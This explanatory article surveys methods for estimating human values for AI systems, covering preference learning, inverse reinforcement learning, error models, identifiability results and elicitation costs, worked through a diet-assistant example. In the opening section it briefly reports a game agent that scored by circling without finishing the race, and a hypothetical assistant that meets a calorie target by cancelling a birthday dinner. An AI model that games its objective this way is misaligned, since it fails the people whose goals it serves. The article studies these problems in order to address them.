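# Estimating human values for AI systems: learning from behaviour, asking people, breaking judgments into parts, and how far the results can be trusted

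## What it means to estimate human values for an AI system

Estimating human values for an AI system means working out, from what people do and say, what they care about and would stand by on reflection, and putting the answer in a form the system can act on. These values can differ from what people happen to choose. The task belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want of them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part (how to get values into a system so that it acts on them) and a normative part (which values, and whose). Estimation involves both. Even a method that learns from examples raises the normative question because, as Gabriel points out, somebody has to pick the examples and decide whether, say, the behaviour of sociopaths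 belongs among them.

### Why a system needs an estimate

Suppose an AI assistant plans Ruth's meals, orders her groceries and books her restaurants, and its designers give it the written goal of keeping her under 2,000 calories a day. The assistant can meet that goal by sending her the same protein bars every day, or by cancelling her birthday dinner. The designers can add a rule about birthdays, but they would also need rules for weddings, flu, religious fasts and dinners with a friend who is offended if she doesn't eat, and they will not think of every case.

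A written goal is usually a proxy for what its writer wanted, and a goal that is almost right can still give terrible results when a capable system pursues it as far as possible. Gabriel illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, and with a real case from the racing game CoastRunners. An artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the game went round in circles, scoring highly, without ever finishing the race. The problem is worse when a system acts much faster than people can follow, because nobody can direct it step by step and it has to decide sensibly in situations that no one foresaw.

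Some tasks avoid most of this difficulty because their results are easy to check. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from the research non-profit Ought, contrasts persuading Bob to buy a book with finding a book that will help him. Anyone can check whether Bob paid, but much of the work in the second task is deciding what would count as help. Similarly, counting Ruth's calories is easy to check, while feeding her well requires deciding what "well" means for her.

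Developers still write down their intentions. Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document that describes the values and behaviour it intends them to have. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so human feedback is no longer the only guide. In March 2026, OpenAI explained its own written rules for models and discussed incomplete instructions, where the model has to fill in details itself while keeping side effects under control. Neither kind of document can contain Ruth's views on aubergines or how much of a rise in blood pressure she would accept for a family dinner, so the model has to estimate them.

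### Four things the assistant could estimate

Ruth orders pizza instead of lentil soup on four Fridays out of five. When her AI assistant asks, she says she prefers the soup. If she spent a weekend reading about her blood pressure and discussing it with her doctor and family, she might decide to cut down on salt all week but keep the Friday pizza, because her children love it. This Friday she has typed "something quick, no dairy" because her nephew is visiting. Her choices, stated preference, considered judgment and present intent are four different grounds for choosing dinner, and they don't all favour the same one.

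A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person can show in a choice or state in an answer. A system can observe choices as they happen, and economists have long studied them as revealed preferences. But people sometimes choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because next year seems far away. They also adapt to what they have had. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people used to deprivation may reconcile themselves to it. If Ruth grew up in a house where nobody could afford fresh fish, she may never order it, and an assistant that learns from her choices will record a dislike she does not have. Choices also provide little evidence about preferences in situations that seldom arise, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough,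 even though much existing practice still relies on clicks.

Asking Ruth what she likes covers meals she has never had the chance to order. Elicitation means obtaining values or preferences by asking, whether through comparisons, ratings or interviews. The difficulty is knowing which question a person has answered. Ruth may give a pizza five stars because it is a good pizza, which doesn't mean it is the right thing for her to eat tonight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes how good something is of its kind from whether a person prefers it all things considered. It also argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. On that view, Ruth's preferences are good evidence about her values but poor goals in themselves.

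Gabriel defines values, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and about what ought to be promoted. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues, with some justification, that this definition is too vague to work with. It instead treats values as the criteria a person uses in choosing, where those criteria matter for their own sake and not as a means to something else. For example, suppose Ruth has a goal of losing five kilos. The value behind it may be being able to run about with her children, and if she found a better way to manage that, she could drop the goal.

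A considered judgment is what a person concludes after time, research and discussion. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) show why such judgments are useful with the example of a student who gets video lectures from a recommender system. Clicks and likes measure quick impressions. The student would do better with the judgment of someone who had spent hours checking the lecture against its sources, because a lecture can look useful at first glance and turn out to be full of errors.

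Gabriel discusses a similar target, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and finds two weaknesses. First, nobody can observe such preferences, so the designer has to correct the observed ones, which brings in the designer's own assumptions. Second, being informed doesn't guarantee that a person's goals are decent or prudent. Someone could know everything about nutrition and still want to starve herself. Some philosophers reply that reason rules out worthless goals as well as bad ways of pursuing them, but Gabriel thinks this claim is too contested to rely on.

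Intent is what a person wants a particular system to do for them now. It differs from the literal instruction. A raw carrot fits "something quick, no dairy", but it isn't what Ruth wants. Working out her intent requires much less of the assistant than working out all her values, so some researchers aim only at intent alignment. A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants. But an intention can be based on a mistake or cause harm, and the assistant may need to know Ruth's values to work out what she intends, as when she says "order whatever is best for me".

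Gabriel's list also includes a person's objective well-being, which a dietician might prefer as the target, and he ultimately favours principles that combine several of these aims. Whichever aim a designer picks, the assistant can observe only choices and answers. Considered judgments are scarce and expensive to collect, and intent is only partly visible, so in practice the assistant has to use what Ruth does and says as evidence for both.

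### Ambitious and narrow value learning

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes two ends of a range in how much a system has to learn about what a person wants. At the ambitious end, the system learns the person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep acting on them if the person died tomorrow. It might spend months or years on subgoals that the person would never have picked. At the narrow end, it learns the smaller goals that the person is already pursuing, such as putting an appointment in the diary.

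Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defined the ambitious version more precisely in *What is ambitious value learning?* (late 2018). The system uses human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, a rule that gives a number to each way things could go, and then makes that number as large as it can. The utility function has to be good enough to optimise without further correction. This is attractive because a system that knew what Ruth cared about could plan meals better than she does, while one that only imitated her would plan them about as well.

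Shah offers this as a way to define the behaviour people want, not as an engineering plan, and he assumes unlimited computing power and data. He even supposes that researchers could put a person into any simulated situation, with false memories of their life, and watch what happens. These assumptions remove several practical problems. A real system might act before its estimate had settled, or meet conditions in which the estimate no longer held.

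Even with all this help, he thinks ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim. To do better than a person, the system needs to know which of that person's actions are mistakes. A commenter on the post added that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so the simulated Ruths would disagree with one another. The commenter suggested first learning how Ruth would like to work out her values, then learning the values themselves only from lives in which she had done it that way. Shah thought this better than most proposals but noted that it assumes people are not mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and the commenter agreed that he himself was almost certainly mistaken about this.

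Narrow value learning is less ambitious. Shah defines it in *What is narrow value learning?* (January 2019) as producing the behaviour people want within some limited domain, with no promise about novel circumstances. Imitation is the simplest method, but it cannot make a system better than the person it imitates. Learning from people's judgments of behaviour can, because people can often recognise a good result they could not have produced, just as someone who cannot cook a Thai curry can tell whether she likes the one she is eating.

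The difference between the two ideas is one of degree and depends on how wide the domain is. An algorithm that learns which foods Ruth enjoys is very narrow, and one that learned her life goals and helped her reach them would be close to the ambitious end. Even a diet assistant goes beyond the subject of food when it weighs salt against Friday evenings with the children.

### From judgments to numbers

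A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and designers train or build a system to make that number large. In reinforcement learning, the system learns to do this by trial and error. A reward function for the diet assistant might add one point for every home-cooked dinner and subtract two for every salty one. Designers who choose these numbers by hand face the Midas problem again, so researchers often learn the numbers from human judgments instead.

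In human feedback training, people compare pairs of answers from a system and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to give higher scores to answers people are more likely to prefer. The developers then train the system to produce answers that score highly.

Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how choices relate to values. The usual one is the logistic choice model. Let U_A and U_B stand for how much a person values options A and B. The probability that she picks A is then

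P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U_A − U_B)))

where b measures how reliably people choose what they value. If b is zero, every choice is a coin toss. As b grows, the person comes closer to picking the more valued option every time.

On Fridays, Ruth picks pizza over soup 80% of the time. If b = 1, the model gives this rate when pizza is worth 1.39 more to her than soup, since 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)) is about 0.80. The 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, her odds of choosing pizza. But b = 2 with a difference in value of 0.69 also gives 80%, as does b = 0.5 with a difference of 2.77, so her choices determine only the product of b and the difference. To learn how much more she values pizza, the assistant has to get b from another source or assume it.

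The parameter b is a very simple error model, an assumption about how people's choices depart from what they value. It treats those departures as random noise. With any positive b, the model assigns pizza a higher value than soup because Ruth picks it more often. If she does so because of a craving, or an advertisement that reaches her phone at six every Friday, the estimated value includes that influence too. Cases like this are a reason to want the richer models that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for, which would describe how people with limited time and attention weigh their values.

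### Ought

Ought, the non-profit behind the example of Bob's book, ran early tests of some of the methods for reaching considered judgments with human participants. It was founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018); Ought's later team page also lists Jungwon Byun as a cofounder. Ought studied how to get good answers from experts when the person asking can neither wait for the outcome nor check the reasoning. For example, she may be deciding whether to have laser eye surgery, with advice from experts who care only about the score she gives that advice. Christiano helped to fund the work, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, recommended a grant of $525,000 in May 2018. Owain Evans of the University of Oxford worked with Ought on predicting considered judgments,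 which the group called slow judgments, though by their own account the dataset they built had serious limitations. Christiano and Evans were both on Ought's board when it sold Ought's intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, and moved most of the staff there, as Ought (2023) announced. Stuhlmüller is Elicit's chief executive.

### The order of the work

Estimation starts with behaviour, which is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is hard to tell a value from a habit. The next step is to ask people directly and test whether their answers stay the same when the question is reworded or repeated later. A quick answer is still not a carefully considered judgment, so the following step is to predict people's considered judgments from their quick answers. When a judgment is too hard for one person to make or check, researchers have tried splitting it into small questions, a method called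 decomposition. Ought ran such experiments with people, and others have since tested both decomposition and debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. Later steps are to combine the estimates of many people who disagree, and to consider a proposal to aim at the user's intent instead of a full account of values. The remaining questions are how much error is acceptable in an estimate that a system will act on, and how far the evidence supports any of these methods.

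## Inferring values from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. These methods reverse reinforcement learning by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. Economists had already been estimating preferences from sequences of choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently arrived at much the same mathematics.

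Copying what people do is simpler than inferring what they value, but it is a poor guide to situations nobody has been in. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want from their cars under the existing tax, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher petrol tax, could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Ruth's diet assistant likewise needs an estimate of what she wants from her meals to plan them for a holiday flat with a single hob, where it has never seen her cook.

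### How the inference works

Suppose the assistant observes Ruth for ten days, and she eats cake on eight of them. It has to estimate how much more she values a day with cake than a day without. To keep the arithmetic simple, it considers only three answers: 1.39 more, no difference, and 1.39 less.

The assistant uses the logistic choice model with b = 1 as its error model. Under this model, Ruth would eat cake on 80% of days if the gap in value is +1.39, on 50% if it is zero and on 20% if it is −1.39. The assistant then calculates the probability of her actual record in each case. For a gap of +1.39 this is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. For a gap of zero it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, and for −1.39 it is about 0.0000016. If the assistant began by treating the three answers as equally likely, Bayes' rule now gives +1.39 a probability of 87%, zero 13% and −1.39 about one in 5,000.

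Real systems compare far more candidates and must handle choices whose rewards come later. For example, Ruth buys butter on Monday because she means to bake on Wednesday. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the situations a person can be in (states), the actions open to her, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount rate that sets how much less later rewards count. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The algorithm uses Q(s, a) in place of the value of cake. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on.

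*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the three error models that most of this work uses. The optimality model assumes that a person always takes an action with the highest Q. Boltzmann rationality extends the logistic choice model to many actions, making the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(bQ(s, a)). The maximal causal entropy model assumes that a person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied, which also produces noisy behaviour.

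Economists use much the same formula as Boltzmann rationality but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see. On the two days without cake, Ruth may have made a mistake, or she may have had a large lunch that the assistant didn't know about. The probabilities are the same either way, but the difference matters if the assistant is supposed to correct her mistakes, because skipping cake after a large lunch isn't a mistake.

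### False beliefs and temptation

Random noise describes many human errors poorly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets smoking. An algorithm that treats her departures from her values as noise may predict her smoking well and still infer that she values it. Evans and colleagues therefore included two systematic kinds of error, false beliefs and present bias, in their model of the person.

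The algorithm represents a person's beliefs, including false ones, as probabilities. The simulated person gives each possible state of the world a probability, updates these probabilities when she observes something, and picks actions that look good on average given what she believes. If she walks to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, the algorithm can conclude that she likes noodles and didn't know the shop's opening hours.

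Hyperbolic discounting models present bias. A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. With d in days and k = 1, $100 now is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are pushed back 30 days, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44 today, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

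Evans and colleagues tested this on small maps with restaurants, each of which gives an immediate reward and a delayed one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doughnut gives +10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while a vegetarian café gives +2 and then +4. With k = 1, a person five steps from the doughnut shop and seven from the café values the doughnut at 0.52 and the café at 0.69, so she sets off for the café. Her shortest route passes the doughnut shop, where the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café, now two steps away, is worth 1.67, so she buys the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call this kind of person Naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A Sophisticated person is just as impatient but foresees this, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

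The algorithm then compares simulated people, each with her own combination of likes, beliefs, impatience and noise level. Each is either Naive, Sophisticated or free of present bias. The algorithm starts by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely, then calculates how probable the observed route would be for each simulated person. When the route heads for the café but ends in the doughnut shop, it infers either that the person is very noisy or that she is Naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

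Three experiments compared these inferences with those of human observers. In one, 120 people who had already seen the character walk to the café twice rated several explanations of a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the Naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the Sophisticated one. In another, 31 people explained the Naive route in their own words and 40 explained the Sophisticated one. None of them knew what the character believed or had done before, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked higher than temptation. The algorithm agreed with people about which three explanations were the most plausible.

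In the last experiment the character went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. An algorithm that leaves out present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. The full version gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three walks agreed, with a margin of seven points either way. That is hard to tell from an even split, so it is better evidence that people don't simply count choices than that most think she prefers the café. A more basic limit is that the standard of comparison was other people's guesses about a character on a map, who had no real preferences to get right or wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

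### Three explanations for the same cake

If an error model can include more than noise, someone has to decide what else it may include. The calculation about Ruth's ten days assumed that b was 1. Without that assumption, at least three different descriptions of Ruth fit the record equally well.

| Explanation | Gap in value | Error model | Chance of cake | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
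| She values cake | +1.39 | b = 1 | 80% | Keep cake in the house |
| She would rather not eat it, and reliably chooses badly | −1.39 | b = −1 | 80% | Keep cake out of the house |
| She has a habit and values neither option more | 0 | Eats cake on 80% of days, whatever she values | 80% | Leave cake out of the plan |

In the second row, the two minus signs cancel, so the logistic formula gives the same 80% as in the first. Her record has a probability of 0.0067 in every row. If the assistant initially assigns each of the three explanations a probability of one third, those probabilities will be the same after ten days, or after ten thousand days at the same rate.

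The assistant can't dismiss the second row for every kind of choice. A person who chose badly in everything would be very strange, but someone who smokes daily and wishes she didn't is close to that row when it comes to cigarettes.

### The easy goal inference problem

Seeing Ruth in more varied situations may not be enough for the assistant to learn what she wants. Christiano explores this with a thought experiment he calls the easy goal inference problem. Like Shah's version of ambitious value learning, it assumes unlimited computing power and data, in this case a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano considers it wide open.

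Ruth's table would have separate rows for cake after a bad night's sleep, cake at a funeral and cake just after reading an article about sugar. It would also list her answer to every question anyone might ask her. An assistant with this table could predict her perfectly, but the table wouldn't show which rows are mistakes. If the assistant acted on its predictions, it would do exactly what she would have done, including ordering the same takeaway when she is tired and forgetting the same birthdays.

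Although a more accurate model is usually better in machine learning, Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets a system imitate that person. To go beyond imitation, the system needs an error model, which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. The usual training methods can't supply an error model because they reward accurate prediction, and a model can predict a mistake just as accurately as a sensible choice.

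Brain science may not help either. Christiano suspects that any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. He also thinks cognitive scientists may conclude that the question was badly defined. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour and imitate experts well, so he worries about what that progress would leave undone.

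### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this difficulty a mathematical form. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p, the planner, is everything that turns it into behaviour, including her intelligence, her biases and her bad habits. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy, π:

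p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still can't tell which planner and reward function produced it, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell which numbers they are. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and whatever a system does on that basis, it can't exclude a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

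Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is better, so that ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved. Two reward functions may also recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. An observer could tell them apart by watching a fully rational person in enough environments, but more environments may not help if the person's rationality is unknown.

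Scientists who have several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They show that three useless pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
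- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

These correspond to a Ruth who acts entirely out of habit, one who always wants to do exactly what she does, and one who always wants to do the opposite.

The three useless pairs are simple because each takes only a few more lines of code than the policy π itself. Let K be the length of the shortest program. Adding one short instruction, "apply p to R", to a program for any pair (p, R) produces the policy, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. Each useless pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the true pair, whatever that is. It also takes very little code to flip the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, so there is always another pair of about the same length as the true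 one, with exactly opposite values.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair people would recognise as right is considerably more complex than the useless ones. A realistic planner must specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about rationality also depend on who makes them. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A program for the right pair must include this information as well as the policy.

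The paper calls this part of its case a conjecture. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Even if the conjecture is wrong, the twin with opposite values is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the right pair.

The observer also needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value, or what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observed behaviour can establish. One is that b is positive, which rules out the possibility that Ruth reliably chooses what she would rather avoid. Telling a liking from a habit requires another assumption, perhaps that people are disappointed to miss something they value but not something they do only from habit. Mindermann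 and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions would let an algorithm learn the rest from data.

### Shared assumptions and narrow domains

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. The participants in the doughnut experiments seem to have shared some of these assumptions when they looked at a line on a map and thought of temptation and closed shops. A system with the same assumptions might judge people's wants and mistakes about as well as people do.

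That would be enough for doughnuts, but it might not be enough to decide whether a devout man who gives away his savings is making a mistake. People disagree about such cases, and the cultural differences that Mindermann and Armstrong cite suggest that they would go on disagreeing. It is also hard for a system to learn the assumptions from data. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the error model and the reward in separate steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they concluded the approach has significant practical difficulties.

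A designer can also keep the task narrow. Christiano accepts that in a narrow enough domain, people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks this can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in driving. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers make mistakes, but their occasional wrong turns look much like random noise. Food is also a narrow subject, but its errors are harder to handle because cravings and advertisements consistently push people's choices in the same direction.

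### How wrong an error model can be

The argument from narrow domains assumes that a roughly right error model leads to a roughly right reward function. Skalse and Abate have studied whether it does. In their set-up, a person with true reward R* behaves according to some process g, while the algorithm assumes a different process f. The algorithm therefore settles on a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), and Skalse and Abate ask how far R_h can be from R*.

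In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate used two standards. The looser one requires R_h to have the same best policies as R*, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The optimality model meets neither standard if the person deviates from it at all. Boltzmann rationality meets the looser standard as long as the person gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often, however she distributes her other choices. The only error it can contain and still meet the stricter standard is a wrong value of b, which rescales the reward without changing the order of the policies. The value of b has to be positive, so this result doesn't cover the Ruth who has b = −1.

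None of the three standard models meets even the looser standard if the algorithm uses the wrong discount rate or an incorrect model of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee an almost correct reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. With any error in the discount rate, however small, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

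Suppose, for example, that the algorithm assumes Ruth values a reward one step away at 0.91 of its full value, when she really values it at 0.90. A reward function might add 910 when she enters a café and subtract 1,000 when she leaves one step later. At the assumed rate these cancel, since 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. The function therefore predicts the same behaviour as one without them, and no amount of observation can rule it out. At Ruth's real rate they add 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10 to the value of entering the café. If the café is really worth 1 less to her than going home, the function will wrongly rank it higher.

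An algorithm biased towards small numbers would never select such a function. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the result, which concerns the worst case among all mathematically possible rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem, but the designer must then ensure that the set still contains the true reward. They also found that very small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This problem is harder to avoid in practice, because a system always estimates a person's policy from a limited number of choices.

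Experimental results are somewhat milder. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of human bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors can shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that the consequences are sometimes catastrophic when an algorithm is wrong about which options a person had.

### Newer results on imperfect people

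A wrong error model can go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that such a model still implies a well-defined reward, though it may not be the person's own. The paper distinguishes this from statistical error, which arises when the algorithm can't represent the policy or values it is trying to estimate. A better statistical fit therefore doesn't correct a wrong account of how Ruth makes choices.

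More encouragingly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about a task's objective, the reward learned from her transfers to new conditions about as well as she does. This holds if some reward close to the true one explains her behaviour. The result fits Skalse and Abate's findings, since Boltzmann rationality tolerates behaviour that a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different values would show. But a craving that makes Ruth abandon her plans at the door of a shop may not be this kind of error.

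People may also still be learning what they like. Someone new to a film service might try comedies and documentaries before discovering that she prefers thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning. They first assumed only that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, the observer can then do well by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. The total error of these guesses is at most one unit more than the bound on her own total loss.

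But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes everything else, because she may settle on thrillers and never reveal whether she prefers musicals to westerns. To estimate the full reward function, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need the stronger assumption that her choices approach Boltzmann rationality, and their method also uses the value of b. Her favourite is enough information for a system that only picks films, but a system that has to choose between a thriller and an early night also needs an estimate of how much she likes thrillers.

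Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, learn from several people whose behaviour falls short of ideal in different ways. Their algorithm is given an upper limit on how far each person falls short, and it keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding a person can only shrink this set. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can close in on the rewards that fit ideal behaviour, even though nobody behaves ideally. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error while theirs becomes arbitrarily accurate. Their experiments with simple grid worlds and with fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

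The result depends heavily on the declared limits, which come from outside the behaviour. If someone declares that Ruth eats almost as well as she could when she doesn't, the algorithm may discard her real values. A reward function that is the same everywhere also satisfies every limit, because nobody can fall short of it. It would mean that Ruth values neither option, and Kim and colleagues need extra conditions to exclude it.

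### Adding what people say

Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other sources of evidence. One obvious source is what people say. If Ruth says she wishes she ate less cake, this counts against the explanation that she simply values it. Strictly speaking, this doesn't get round the theorem, because what she says is also behaviour. Christiano's table already includes it, and a planner that makes her eat against her values could also make her speak against them.

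Answers and choices tend to go wrong for different reasons, though. An advertisement at six in the evening affects what Ruth orders more than what she says the next morning. Politeness affects what she tells her sister about her sister's baking, but not how much of it she eats when she is alone. When her choices and answers agree, it is less likely that both are misleading. When they disagree, the assistant needs a model of the errors in her answers as well as in her choices. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, the assistant could fall back on protecting her ability to choose for herself, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. For Ruth, that could mean leaving the cake in the cupboard and letting her decide.

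## Asking people directly

Like most people, Ruth would probably say yes if an assistant asked whether she wanted to eat less cake. Her answer wouldn't show how much enjoyment she would give up for her health, or whether she would still want cake at her children's birthday parties. To find that out, the designer of an elicitation method has to choose what to ask about, what form the answers should take and which question to ask next.

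### Decisions, outcomes and reasons

The assistant could ask Ruth about a single decision, such as whether to have pizza or soup tonight. That question is easy to answer, but she may not know what a year of such decisions would do to her blood pressure. It could instead ask about outcomes, such as whether she would accept slightly higher blood pressure in return for a relaxed family dinner every week. She then only has to say what she wants, and the assistant can work out the menus. Or it could ask for her reasons. If she likes Friday pizza because her children stay at the table and talk, the assistant can look for other dinners that have the same effect.

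Developers of AI models mostly collect paired comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Ratings seem to contain more information, but two people may mean different things by four stars. Comparisons avoid this problem, but as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, they don't show why a person chose as she did, how strongly she feels, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public.

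One study analysed 1,500 short written answers, from people in 75 countries, about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people understood it differently. Some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which people can't express by choosing between two answers. The drawback of written answers is that somebody has to interpret them. When two people independently sorted a tenth of these answers by the values they mentioned, their agreement was only moderate (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

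### Turning comparisons into numbers

To train a reward model, developers usually fit its scores to comparisons with the logistic choice model, setting b to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the current scores give to the option the person chose.

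Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.5, and so predicts that people will choose A 62% of the time. The loss is 0.47 if someone chooses A and 0.97 if they choose B. Training changes the scores more when they choose B, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

A reward model for a chatbot needs far more comparisons than one person would answer. To learn an individual's values from a few dozen comparisons, designers often assume a linear utility function, which multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each dinner has a score for health and a score for enjoyment, both from 0 to 1. Ruth puts a weight of w on health and 1 − w on enjoyment, and the assistant has to estimate w.

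The assistant first offers her a dinner that is 0.2 healthier than another and 0.2 less enjoyable. She gains 0.2w and loses 0.2(1 − w), so she should accept only if w is above 0.5. If she accepts, the assistant offers a dinner that is 0.1 healthier and 0.3 less enjoyable, which she should accept only if w is above 0.75. Choosing each question based on earlier answers is called active elicitation.

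### The cost of asking

Each of these questions halves the range in which w can lie. After 7 error-free answers, the range is 1/2⁷ = 1/128 wide.

Now suppose that 15% of Ruth's answers are wrong at random. In information theory, an answer that is always right carries one bit, which is enough to halve the range. An answer that is wrong 15% of the time carries

1 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15 + 0.85 log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.39 bits

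The assistant needs 7 bits, and 7/0.39 is about 17.9, so it must ask at least 18 questions to find the weight reliably. Even 18 is optimistic, because the questions that would halve the range are the ones on which Ruth is nearly indifferent, and under the logistic model her answers to those will be close to coin tosses. Her errors also may not be random, which a designer can partly check by repeating questions.

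Most decisions also involve more than one trade-off. If a decision depends on six weights that add up to 1, five have to be estimated, and the sixth follows from them. Asking about each of the five separately, at the same precision, would take 35 error-free answers, or about 90 if 15% of the answers are wrong.

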